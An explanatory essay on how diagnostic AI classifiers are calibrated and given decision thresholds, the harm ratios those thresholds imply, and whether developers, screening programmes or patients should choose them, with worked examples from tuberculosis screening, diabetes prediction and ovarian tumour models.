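# What developers and clinicians each know about how diagnostic AI is calibrated, and what expert oversight requires

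## How a classifier's score becomes a diagnosis the clinician sees

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that sorts patients into classes, most often "disease present" and "disease absent". It may work from an image, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, or from a record of laboratory results and past illnesses. Hospitals and screening programmes use these models to pick out people who need follow-up, such as a sputum test, a biopsy or an earlier appointment. The model outputs a number, called the score. Before the doctor sees it, other people have often converted it into another form, such as a percentage risk, a coloured tier or a flag.

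Before a classifier's score becomes a diagnosis on the clinician's screen, someone has to decide what chance of disease a score of, say, 0.3 represents, and how high the score must be before the system flags a patient. Usually the developer, the company or research team that trained the model, makes both decisions. The clinician who answers for the diagnosis sees the result. Yet hospitals and regulators commonly rely on that clinician for expert oversight, meaning a qualified person's ability to detect a wrong output or a wrong setting and act on it. It is an open question whether a clinician can do that without knowing how the developer made these decisions, and answering it first requires identifying exactly what the decisions are.

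### From the image to the flag

Developers start with cases that already have a confirmed diagnosis. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the outputs fit the diagnoses in the largest part of these cases, the training set. The remaining cases are the held-out data. Developers use some of them (the validation set) to tune settings and the rest (the test set) to measure how the finished system performs on patients whose cases weren't used to build it.

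For each new case, a neural network first computes a logit, z, which can be any positive or negative number or zero. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. The score has the form of a probability, but the calculation does not guarantee that it is the actual probability of disease.

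In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and compared its confidence in its answers with how often they were right. The network was overconfident, with an average gap of 16.5 percentage points. They suggest that a large network soon classifies almost every training case correctly, after which training can still lower its penalty by pushing scores towards 0 and 1, but they do not claim to have proved this.

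Medical models can also be miscalibrated because developers often train them on a more even mix of sick and healthy people than is found where the models are used, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. Suppose a model is trained on equal numbers of each and then used where 1% of people are ill. If the disease looks the same in both places, Bayes' rule implies that a score of 0.5 now corresponds to a 1% risk.

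After training, in the calibration stage, the developer adjusts the scores (probability calibration) and picks the score at or above which the system flags a case (the decision threshold). Someone also has to decide which of these numbers the user sees.

### Two jobs with one name

Specialists use the word "calibration" for two different jobs, and a clinician who asks about a product's calibration may get an answer about either.

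For statisticians and machine-learning researchers, calibration means that predicted risks match observed frequencies, so among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have the disease. People who run tuberculosis screening often use the word to mean choosing a cut-off. The World Health Organization's toolkit for doing this is titled *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Médecins Sans Frontières screening project in Manila.

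The Manila team used CAD4TB, a program by the Dutch company Delft Imaging that scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100. They ran 641 earlier X-rays through it and ranked the scores. Radiologists had referred 224 of the 641 people for a laboratory test, and the 224th highest score was 27.03, so a threshold near 27 would refer about as many people. The manufacturer recommended 60, but the team started at 25, raised the threshold to 28 after two weeks because the laboratory couldn't handle all the referrals, and settled on 32 about eight months later.

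The score was still not a probability. Of the 347 people with scores from 32 to 35 who gave sputum, 12 (3.5%) had tuberculosis. If the scores were probabilities, about a third would have had it. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against the disease, also warns users that a score of 30 from one program does not indicate the same likelihood of tuberculosis as a score of 30 from another.

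Both jobs belong to the calibration stage, and both are the subject here. The terms "probability calibration" and "threshold setting" keep them apart.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The common methods of probability calibration leave the trained model alone and work on its output, using held-out cases with known diagnoses. Platt scaling replaces the score with

q = σ(a·z + b)

where q is the new probability and z the logit. An algorithm picks a and b to minimise the negative log-likelihood on the held-out cases. This penalty, also known as log-loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes cost most. The number b shifts every patient's risk up or down, while a spreads the risks out or draws them together.

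Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a simplification of Platt scaling, keeps a single number, the temperature T. In the two-class form that appears in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), it reads

q = σ(z/T)

A temperature above 1 pulls all risks towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. On the CIFAR-100 network, this adjustment cut the average gap from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. But a logit of zero gives a risk of 0.5 whatever T is, so for a yes-or-no diagnosis the method can correct scores that are too extreme but not scores that are all too high.

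Isotonic regression, which has no fixed formula, sorts the held-out cases by score and fits the never-descending staircase with the smallest squared error. The height of each step is the share of people in that range of scores who have the disease. If 6 of the 200 people on one step have the disease, everyone whose score later falls in that range is assigned a risk of 3%. The staircase can fit any distortion that leaves patients in the right order. This flexibility increases the risk of overfitting, or copying accidents of the sample, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) also notes.

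No calibration method helps every time. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five methods on 21 kinds of classifier, using tabular data rather than images. Platt scaling lowered the log-loss in only 49.8% of instances, but improved it by nearly 10% on average. Isotonic regression made the log-loss slightly worse on average. Several of the strongest models seldom benefited from calibration. Some of the harm may come from setting aside cases for calibration that could have been used for training, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the calibration method itself. A hospital therefore learns little from hearing that a developer applied Platt scaling, and needs to see the results of a calibration check done afterwards.

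### Reading the check

Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot. They sort test patients by predicted risk and divide them into groups, often ten of equal size. Each group is a point on the plot, with its average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of its patients who had the disease on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model overestimates risk where points fall below the diagonal and underestimates it where they fall above.

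Two numbers summarize the calibration plot, and both come from a logistic regression of the true outcome on the model's logit. The calibration intercept shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. Its target is 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are spread appropriately. Its target is 1, and a value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which makes them too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk.

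Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for blocked coronary arteries. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so it overestimated risk and its predictions were too extreme. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, checked ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. The intercept was 0.81 and the slope 0.93. The spread of its predictions was about right, but 23% more women had cancer than it predicted.

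Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to a single figure. For each group, take the gap between predicted risk and observed share, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |observed_g − predicted_g|

Here n_g is the number of people in group g and N is the total number of people. A perfect ECE is zero. The ECE depends on how the analyst draws the groups, and it doesn't show the direction of the error. An ECE of 5% could mean overestimation, underestimation, or overestimation at one end of the scale and underestimation at the other. The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues therefore treats the plot, with confidence intervals, as the key tool. For a precise curve, their 2019 article cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without.

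A model can pass all these checks and still be useless. If 1% of a population has a disease and the model gives everybody a risk of 1%, it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell sick people from healthy ones. That ability is called discrimination. It is commonly measured by the AUC (or AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the rank order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

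Poor calibration can do harm when a threshold turns a risk score into a treatment decision. Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, had almost the same AUC in a validation on 2 million patients (0.771 and 0.776). With a threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206. A doctor using either model would have seen the same 20% rule. Flores and colleagues note that for a single yes-or-no flag, scores only need to fall on the correct side of the threshold. But a doctor who quotes the percentage to a patient needs it to be accurate at every level of risk.

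### One model, two thresholds

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The classifier gives each person a score, and the system flags everyone whose score reaches a set threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag. Together they make up the operating point. At threshold A, sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 80%. At threshold B, which is higher, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 95%.

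| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased people found | 95 | 80 |
| Diseased people missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 495 |
| Healthy people left alone | 7,920 | 9,405 |
| All flags (flag rate) | 2,075 (20.8%) | 575 (5.8%) |
| Positive predictive value | 95 / 2,075 = 4.6% | 80 / 575 = 13.9% |
| Negative predictive value | 7,920 / 7,925 = 99.94% | 9,405 / 9,425 = 99.79% |

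The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are healthy. Both depend on how common the disease is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were ill and the operating point stayed at A, the system would flag 950 of them and 1,800 healthy people, and the positive predictive value would rise from 4.6% to 34.5% (950 of 2,750).

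Switching between thresholds A and B changes neither the model's weights nor anyone's score, and the AUC stays the same because both operating points lie on the same ROC curve. Only the 1,500 people with scores between the two thresholds get a different result: A flags them and B does not. Fifteen of them have the disease, which is 1%, the same rate as in the whole population. Threshold A therefore finds 15 more cases than B, with 99 more false alarms for each one. Whether one more case is worth 99 more false alarms is a judgement about harm that cannot be derived from any property of the model.

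About one in 22 flagged patients has the disease under setting A, compared with about one in seven under setting B. The flag looks the same under both settings, so a clinician who sees only the flag cannot tell which rate applies.

### Both steps in a working system

DIASENTINEL, a system from Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in Taiwan and several American universities, went through both steps, and its developers published the numbers. It uses a patient's health record to estimate the chance of new type 2 diabetes within a year (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, *DIASENTINEL*, 2026). The raw score comes from Qwen2.5-14B, a language model that the team trained further for this task.

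The raw scores were far too high, averaging about 0.213 when only about 6.0% of the patients developed diabetes within the year. Shueh and colleagues applied Platt scaling with a = 1.0049 and b = −1.5693, which lowered the mean to 0.060. Since a is almost exactly 1, nearly all of the correction comes from b, which divides everyone's odds of disease by about 4.8 (e to the power 1.5693). A raw score of 0.50 becomes a risk of 17%. The two parameters suggest that the raw scores were too high overall but spread about right, although Shueh and colleagues call them overconfident. Temperature scaling could not have corrected this because it has no shift term like b.

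The team then set two thresholds to sort patients into three tiers. A risk of 0.056 or more counts as high, from 0.035 up to 0.056 as medium, and anything lower as low. The team chose 0.056 because it maximised Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1; on the validation set it gave 72% sensitivity and 62% specificity. They chose 0.035 to reach a sensitivity of at least 90%. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues object to using Youden's J in medicine because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important and in effect puts the best threshold at the disease's prevalence. The DIASENTINEL cut-off of 0.056 was indeed close to the incidence of 0.060.

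On 4,982 held-out patients the predicted risks held up well tier by tier:

| Tier | Patients | Mean predicted risk | Observed incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,619 | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| Medium | 1,184 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Low | 2,179 | 2.4% | 2.2% |

With the tiers as groups, the ECE is about 0.25 percentage points. This is good evidence that the tiers are well calibrated, but weaker evidence for any one patient's percentage, because the high tier includes everyone from 5.6% upwards. Shueh and colleagues say they have not yet checked calibration separately for men and women. At the operating point shown in the table, about a third of patients land in the high tier, and some 88% of those do not develop diabetes within the year. Based on the rounded figures, the high tier contains roughly 63% of the future cases. The share was 72% on the validation set, but a threshold often looks best on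 the data used to choose it.

A threshold must be on the same scale as the scores it is applied to. A calibrated risk of 0.056 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.22. If the team had mistakenly set the threshold at 0.056 on the raw scale, the high tier would have included everyone with a real risk above roughly 1.2%. The paper reports results on both scales, so readers need to know which one a given threshold refers to. A raw-score threshold of 0.5 gives 47% sensitivity and 84% specificity, and an "optimized" raw-score threshold of 0.5622 gives 44% and 87%, but neither is the screening threshold.

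Clinicians who use the system see the patient's risk tier, the calibrated risk, an indicator of how complete the patient's data are, and a written report with the results of automatic checks. They can accept or override each check. A patient at 5.5% risk appears in the medium tier and one at 5.7% in the high tier. The controls that Shueh and colleagues describe do not let clinicians change the cut-offs between tiers, or a and b.

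### Who decides, who sees, who can change it

Other products divide the work differently. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand (RCRT, 2026) lists a user-defined threshold in its description of CAD4TB, and the Manila team made full use of that option. Based on design sessions with 13 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya, *It depends* (2024) treats the decision threshold as a setting to configure for each clinic. Probability calibration tends to remain the developer's job. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) include it among the tasks a development team should finish before clinical evaluation, but they want clinicians to help choose the level of uncertainty at which a system should withhold its answer.

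The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual products vary. The deploying institution is the hospital or screening programme that buys, configures and monitors the system.

| Choice | Who normally makes it | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and model weights | Developer | Developer; others only as far as the developer publishes | Developer |
| Held-out cases for calibration | Developer | Developer; others only as far as the developer publishes | Developer; an institution can supply its own confirmed cases |
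| Probability calibration (method and parameters) | Developer | Developer; clinicians see at most the resulting percentage | Developer; an institution only if it has the scores and the true diagnoses |
| Default decision threshold | Developer | Developer, and the institution if the documents state it; clinicians may see only the flag | Developer; the institution where the product has a user-defined threshold |
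| Local decision threshold | Deploying institution, sometimes with the developer | Institution; clinicians if the institution informs them | Institution, within the product's settings |
| Display (score, percentage, tier or flag) | Developer | Everyone sees the display; only the developer may know what it leaves out | Developer; the institution where settings allow |
| What happens to the patient | Clinician, with the patient | Clinician and patient | Clinician and patient |

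## What a threshold assumes about the cost of errors

Anyone who sets a decision threshold also decides, knowingly or not, how many false alarms one more detected case is worth. Developers and hospitals often don't state that number, but simple algebra is enough to calculate it from the threshold, as long as the scores are true probabilities.

### From two harms to a cut-off

Take a patient whose probability of disease is p, and a doctor who can either act, by ordering a biopsy for example, or do nothing. Let C be the harm of acting on a healthy person and B the benefit of acting on a sick one, in the same units. Acting brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when

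p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. Rearranging the formula gives B / C = (1 − t) / t, so at a threshold of 0.10 the ratio is 0.90 / 0.10, or 9. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate the ratio with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%, and in effect treats missing a cancer as nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. The ratio is 99 at a threshold of 1%, 19 at 5%, 4 at 20%, and 1 at 50%.

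B, the harm of missing a cancer, includes only the harm that finding it would have prevented. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) use the ovarian tumour model ADNEX as an example. They score each outcome by the percentage of women who would die or become severely ill: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for unnecessary surgery and 0 for a healthy woman left untreated. B is then 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. If treatment were much worse and only reduced the 95 to 85, B would be 10 and the threshold 33%. A new drug can therefore make an old threshold wrong even if the classifier hasn't changed.

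Some developers use a statistical rule to set the threshold, but the rule implies a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm. Minimising the number of misclassified patients, for instance, treats the two errors as equally bad. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026), an audit of autism screening models, shows how much the threshold can change with this ratio. For one model, the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors was 0.48 when a missed child counted the same as a false alarm, 0.34 when a miss counted double, 0.14 at five to one and 0.02 at ten to one.

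### When the score is not a probability

The formula applies to a patient's actual risk, so if the scores are miscalibrated, the ratio a reader calculates from the threshold will be wrong, sometimes by a lot. The Manila project's final threshold of 32, read as a probability, would imply that a missed case of tuberculosis is about twice as bad as an unnecessary sputum test. But the true rate of tuberculosis just above the threshold was 3.5%, so the project was accepting about 28 negative tests there for each case it found.

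The ADNEX data in Wynants and colleagues give a subtler example. With equal weights for the two errors, the formula gives a threshold of 50%, but the cut-off that minimised misclassifications was 31%. The model seems to have underestimated risk between these two cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 31% to 50% lowers sensitivity from 88% to 76% and raises specificity from 85% to 90%. Since 41% of the women had cancer, this means that about 49 women with cancer and 30 with benign tumours per 1,000 had predicted risks between the cut-offs. Roughly 62% of the women in that range therefore had cancer, although the model gave them risks of 31% to 50%. Anyone reading the 31% cut-off as a probability would conclude that its user considered a missed cancer twice as bad as an unnecessary operation, although in these data it came from weighting the two errors equally.

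A developer may suspect that a model is miscalibrated without knowing whether its predictions are too high or too low. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) analyses this problem mathematically. Suppose the harms imply a threshold of 5% and a patient's predicted risk is 4%. If the prediction is right, the patient should go untreated. If it is too low, leaving the patient untreated could forfeit a benefit 19 times the harm of needless treatment. Rothblum and Yona propose the threshold that minimises worst-case regret, meaning the largest possible shortfall compared with the best threshold in hindsight. When the harms are this lopsided, they hedge by treating some patients below 5%. This is sensible, but a hospital can then no longer work out the ratio of harms from the threshold and has to ask the developer for it.

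### Net benefit

Once someone has stated a ratio, it can also serve to judge whether a classifier is worth using. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the risk at which a patient would opt for treatment and take it as a measure of how that patient weighs the two errors. They then count false alarms against true positives at that rate of exchange:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t / (1 − t)

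Vickers and colleagues imagine a test for high-grade prostate cancer in men with a raised PSA, a blood marker. One man in ten has the cancer, and the test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 men, it finds 40 of the 100 cancers and gives 90 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms offset one true positive, so the net benefit is 40 − 90/9 = 30 per 1,000, or 0.03. Using the test is worth as much as finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. The alternatives are to biopsy nobody, which has a net benefit of zero by definition, or to biopsy everybody. The table gives the results per 1,000 men at three thresholds.

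| Threshold | Ratio B / C | Biopsy men with a positive test | Biopsy everybody | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 35.3 | 52.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 30.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 17.5 | −125.0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, the test does worse than no test, because a man that worried about cancer should go straight to biopsy. The test is the best of the three strategies for thresholds between about 7% and 31%. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, showing the range in which a model helps. The range that researchers consider reasonable can be wide. *Circulating Thioredoxin 1 as an Adjunct to Mammography for Breast Cancer Detection* (2026), a study of a blood test, plots thresholds from 1% to 30%, which correspond to ratios from 99 down to about 2. The curve shows which preferences a product suits, but people still have to decide whose preferences should count.

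### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science were debating how the cost of errors should affect standards of evidence long before diagnostic classifiers existed. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner observed that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. On this view, ethical judgements are part of the scientist's own work, not just part of applying the results. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

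Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever must act. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who states that the probability is 0.3 has already accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports 0.3. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In one of Douglas's examples, pathologists disagreed about which borderline liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin showed cancer. A pathologist who calls the borderline slides malignant will tend to make the chemical look more dangerous than one who calls them benign.

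When a classifier only flags patients, somebody has already decided how much evidence is enough, as Rudner described. A product that displays a calibrated risk is consistent with Jeffrey's advice. Rudner's rejoinder still partly applies to it, because developers must decide whose diagnosis counts as the truth in the training data and how much calibration error to tolerate. But these judgements affect the patient less directly than the threshold does, and a clinician who sees a risk of 8% can at least ask whether that is high enough to act on.

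### The case against thresholds that developers fix

Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, apply this reasoning to medical software, with breast cancer screening as their example. They note that many classifiers produce a probability, which gives the designer three options. The software can hide the probability and use a built-in threshold to turn it into a recommendation. It can show the probability and leave the decision to the clinician. Or it can combine the probability with information about the patient's attitude to risk to make a recommendation for that patient.

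Birch and colleagues argue that a programmer who sets one threshold for everybody fails to respect patient autonomy. Choosing a threshold means weighing a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall, and patients weigh these differently. One woman might accept surgical complications to be sure of not missing a tumour, while another might fear needless treatment more. Birch and colleagues propose that the clinic draw up a "risk-value profile" for each patient before the scan, using a questionnaire modelled on those that financial advisers use. The questions would cover false alarms, missed cancers, overtreatment, overdiagnosis (finding a disease that would never have caused harm), and how much the patient values extra years of life at various levels of health.

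Adding the question of whether a human reads the scan gives six possible pathways:

| Pathway | What the AI provides | Clinician's part | Patient's values considered? | Verdict of Birch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Probability of cancer | Reads the image and recommends, using the patient's profile | Yes | Worth developing |
| B | Recommendation tailored to the patient's profile | Reads the image, then follows or overturns it | Yes | Worth developing |
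| C | Probability of cancer | Reads the image and recommends without a profile | No | Erodes trust |
| D | Recommendation at a fixed threshold | Reads the image, then follows or overturns it | No | Erodes trust |
| E | Recommendation at a fixed threshold | None | No | Likely to undermine trust severely |
| F | Recommendation tailored to the patient's profile | None | Yes | Likely to undermine trust at present |

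In pathway C, the clinician knows the probability and can apply any threshold. Birch and colleagues still object because the patient has had no say in the threshold, so they consider disclosure to the clinician only half of what is needed. *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI article based on an interview with Creel, presents the proposal somewhat differently. It describes the tailored recommendation as one that leaves out the doctor, which is pathway F, and reports that the team recommends showing the doctor the probability. The original paper also supports pathway B.

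Birch and colleagues surveyed patient-advocacy groups in the United States. Most respondents were comfortable with some use of AI, but only alongside a human reader. Most were worried that a human or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their scan from them, and most disliked the idea of anyone managing that uncertainty without regard to their preferences. One respondent doubted that AI could "effectively weigh my personal input". The paper gives no percentages, and members of advocacy groups have probably thought about screening more than most patients. The survey is fair evidence that some engaged patients object to hidden thresholds. It did not test whether they could give questionnaire answers suitable for calculating a personal threshold.

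The paper also unintentionally shows how easily people can overlook what a threshold assumes about errors. Its example of a built-in rule recommends recall when the probability of cancer is above 70%. If that were a calibrated probability, the rule would imply that an unnecessary recall is more than twice as bad as a missed cancer. Wynants and colleagues point out that thresholds for severe illness rarely exceed 50%, since doctors generally consider a missed case the worse error. The 70% was only an illustration, but if four specialists writing about value judgements can choose such a figure, a busy purchaser reading a product manual could easily fail to notice one.

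### Can patients supply the numbers?

Birch and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with the questionnaire. Its wording can change the answers. Many patients haven't heard of overdiagnosis and so can't weigh it. People who are usually relaxed about risk may want to be cautious on this occasion, so the questionnaire needs an override. Some patients will have no preference or will decline to give one, so the software still needs a sensible default threshold. If many patients skip the questionnaire, somebody will still be choosing the threshold for most of the population, and it will again matter who that is and whether they publish their reasons.

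Specialists in decision analysis have tried to measure such preferences for decades. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between a guaranteed number of years in imperfect health and a bet that results in either the same number of years in normal health or death. The interviewer changes the odds until the person has no preference, and those odds give the value of the imperfect state. The procedure is slow, and the answers depend on framing and context. Researchers often survey a sample of the population instead, which brings back the problem of applying a group's values to an individual.

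There is some direct evidence that such answers can be unstable, although it comes from doctors. In *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked 214 hospital physicians what probability of a blood clot they would consider high risk in an inpatient, and how many inpatients they would be willing to treat to prevent one clot. The two answers should imply related thresholds, but the correlation across physicians was −0.05, or effectively none. If trained doctors can't give consistent numbers about a familiar treatment, a patient's questionnaire score is a weak basis for moving a threshold from, say, 4% to 7%.

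The risk estimate is itself uncertain. Birch and colleagues suggest showing a range instead of a single probability when the training data were few or unrepresentative. Sengupta and Panda (2026) argue in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It* that patients can often rank outcomes ("I prioritize avoiding stroke over avoiding daily medication") but can't meaningfully say how much more one matters than another, so a small error in either the risk or the values may reverse the recommended action. Their argument is theoretical and hasn't been tested by experiment, but it fits the clot survey. It is a stronger objection to pathway B, where the software does the arithmetic out of sight, than to pathway A, where the clinician and patient can discuss a borderline case. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that pathway A means more work for the clinician, but still conclude that tailoring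 is "vastly preferable" to a threshold from the developer.

### One threshold for a whole programme

Public screening programmes have reasons to prefer a single threshold, and the argument from autonomy doesn't answer all of them. A patient's values determine how much a false alarm matters to that patient, but not how much it harms others. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists for specialists are long, each false positive delays someone who needs treatment, so false positives should count for more. The Manila laboratory faced a similar limit when it couldn't handle all the referrals. If every anxious person could choose a low threshold, other patients would bear some of the harm.

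A shared threshold is also easier to check, because a programme can measure sensitivity and specificity at a single operating point, compare clinics, and notice when results drift. If cut-offs were personal, differences between clinics might only reflect differences in how patients filled in a form. In emergency care, there is also often no time to discuss values.

The closest detailed argument for standardising thresholds concerns clot prevention in hospitals rather than screening. Guidelines recommend preventive drugs only for patients at "high risk" without specifying what probability of a clot that means. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, argue that this encourages inconsistent prescribing and overprescribing. They want guidelines to state a range, suggesting 0.9% to 1.5%, and let hospitals choose a threshold within it according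 to their resources and patients. Even within that narrow range, the choice changes the share of inpatients who count as high risk from about 19% at 1.5% to about 35% at 0.9%.

A programme that sets a common threshold still makes a value judgement for its patients. Unlike a developer setting a default, however, a public body can state the ratio, consult the people affected and be held to its reasons. Such bodies sometimes disagree, but they do so in public. Wynants and colleagues recount that two American heart associations lowered the threshold for preventive treatment in 2013, and that the US Preventive Services Task Force later raised it. Hospitals can do something similar on a small scale. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes the PREDICT programme, in which the clinical team sees the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity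 at several thresholds before choosing one.

These considerations support Birch and colleagues' view of the developer's role more firmly than their case for tailoring thresholds to individual patients. A developer has no particular standing to decide how many needless biopsies are acceptable in a given town to find one cancer, and may know nothing about local waiting lists. But this doesn't mean each patient needs a personal cut-off. The case for tailoring is good when a treatment decision affects mainly the patient. For the first step of a mass screening programme, a common threshold with a published rationale and room for individual exceptions seems at least as defensible.

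### What the outputs reveal

If nobody discloses the threshold or its rationale, a clinician could try to infer them from experience with the product, but some of the relevant quantities are hard to observe. The clinician can calculate the flag rate on the first day by counting flags. The positive predictive value takes longer because the flagged patients must first have biopsies or laboratory tests. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate because the cases the system missed are among people nobody tested.

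Threshold B in the earlier example flagged 575 of 10,000 people, 80 of whom had the disease. A clinic that followed up the flagged patients would learn both figures, but not how many people had the disease in all. If there were 100, as the example assumed, sensitivity was 80%; if there were 160, it was 50%; if there were 400, it was 20%. The flag rate and predictive value are the same in all three cases, and specificity stays at about 95% because nearly everyone in the population is healthy. For a rare disease, following up only flagged patients can therefore give a clinic a close estimate of specificity but almost no information about sensitivity.

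The predictive value does not reveal the threshold either. It is an average over everyone flagged, including people whose disease is obvious, while the threshold is the lowest predicted risk at which a person is flagged. In the data of Wynants and colleagues, 64% of the women flagged by ADNEX at a 6% threshold had cancer. A gynaecologist who saw only the flags and the surgical results could reasonably suppose that the system flags only women at high predicted risk, when it flags women whose predicted risk is as low as 6%. If the screen also shows the scores, the gynaecologist can soon infer the cut-off from the lowest flagged score, but not what probability that score represents.

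Learning about missed cases requires following up the people who were not flagged. The most direct method is to give a random sample of them the full diagnostic test, but if one unflagged person in 500 is ill, testing 1,000 would find only about two cases. The economist and physician Ziad Obermeyer faced a similar problem when studying doctors' decisions to test for heart attacks. The slides *Diagnosing Physician Error* outline two alternatives. One is to look for later harm, such as cardiac arrest or death, among patients whom the doctors did not test. The other is to find circumstances that raise or lower the testing rate for reasons unrelated to the patients, and compare the results. Both approaches need linked records and an analyst. Individual clinicians can't carry them out from their own caseload, although they may catch particular misses if they read every image themselves.

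Staff notice false alarms more readily than missed cases, which may also bias local adjustments to the threshold. False alarms fill clinics and irritate patients every day, while a missed case may surface a year later in another hospital. A team that adjusts its threshold by experience will have many reasons to raise it and few to lower it, unless it deliberately collects data on missed cases.

### Thresholds learned from past behaviour

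One can also infer a threshold from what doctors already do. Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, tried this with statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. They studied 4,705 Stanford Medicine patients who had a cholesterol test before 2013 and no history of heart disease or diabetes. For each patient, they calculated the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with the pooled cohort equations, a standard American risk model first published in 2013, and recorded whether a doctor had prescribed a statin within 180 days. They then fitted a curve for the chance of a prescription at each level of risk.

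The curve alone doesn't provide a threshold, because doctors didn't suddenly begin to prescribe at any one level of risk. Patel and colleagues read it in two ways. The risk at which half the patients would receive a statin was 23.0%, which they interpret as the point where doctors are indifferent between treating and not treating. The risk at which the chance of a prescription matched the overall prescribing rate of 22.2% was only 3.6%. By the formula above, these readings imply ratios of about 3 and 27. They acknowledge that the lower figure has no basis in decision theory and offer it as a reference point. Both figures were nearly the same among 23,291 patients whom doctors assessed after 2013, at 23.7% and 3.9%.

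A hospital about to install a classifier can use such a threshold to see how far the proposed setting departs from its current practice, and afterwards to look for high-risk patients whom doctors have left untreated. Researchers have also begun to test AI with thresholds of this kind. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* (2026) uses three cut-offs, including 42.3%, the probability at which an earlier study found that half of primary care clinicians would treat.

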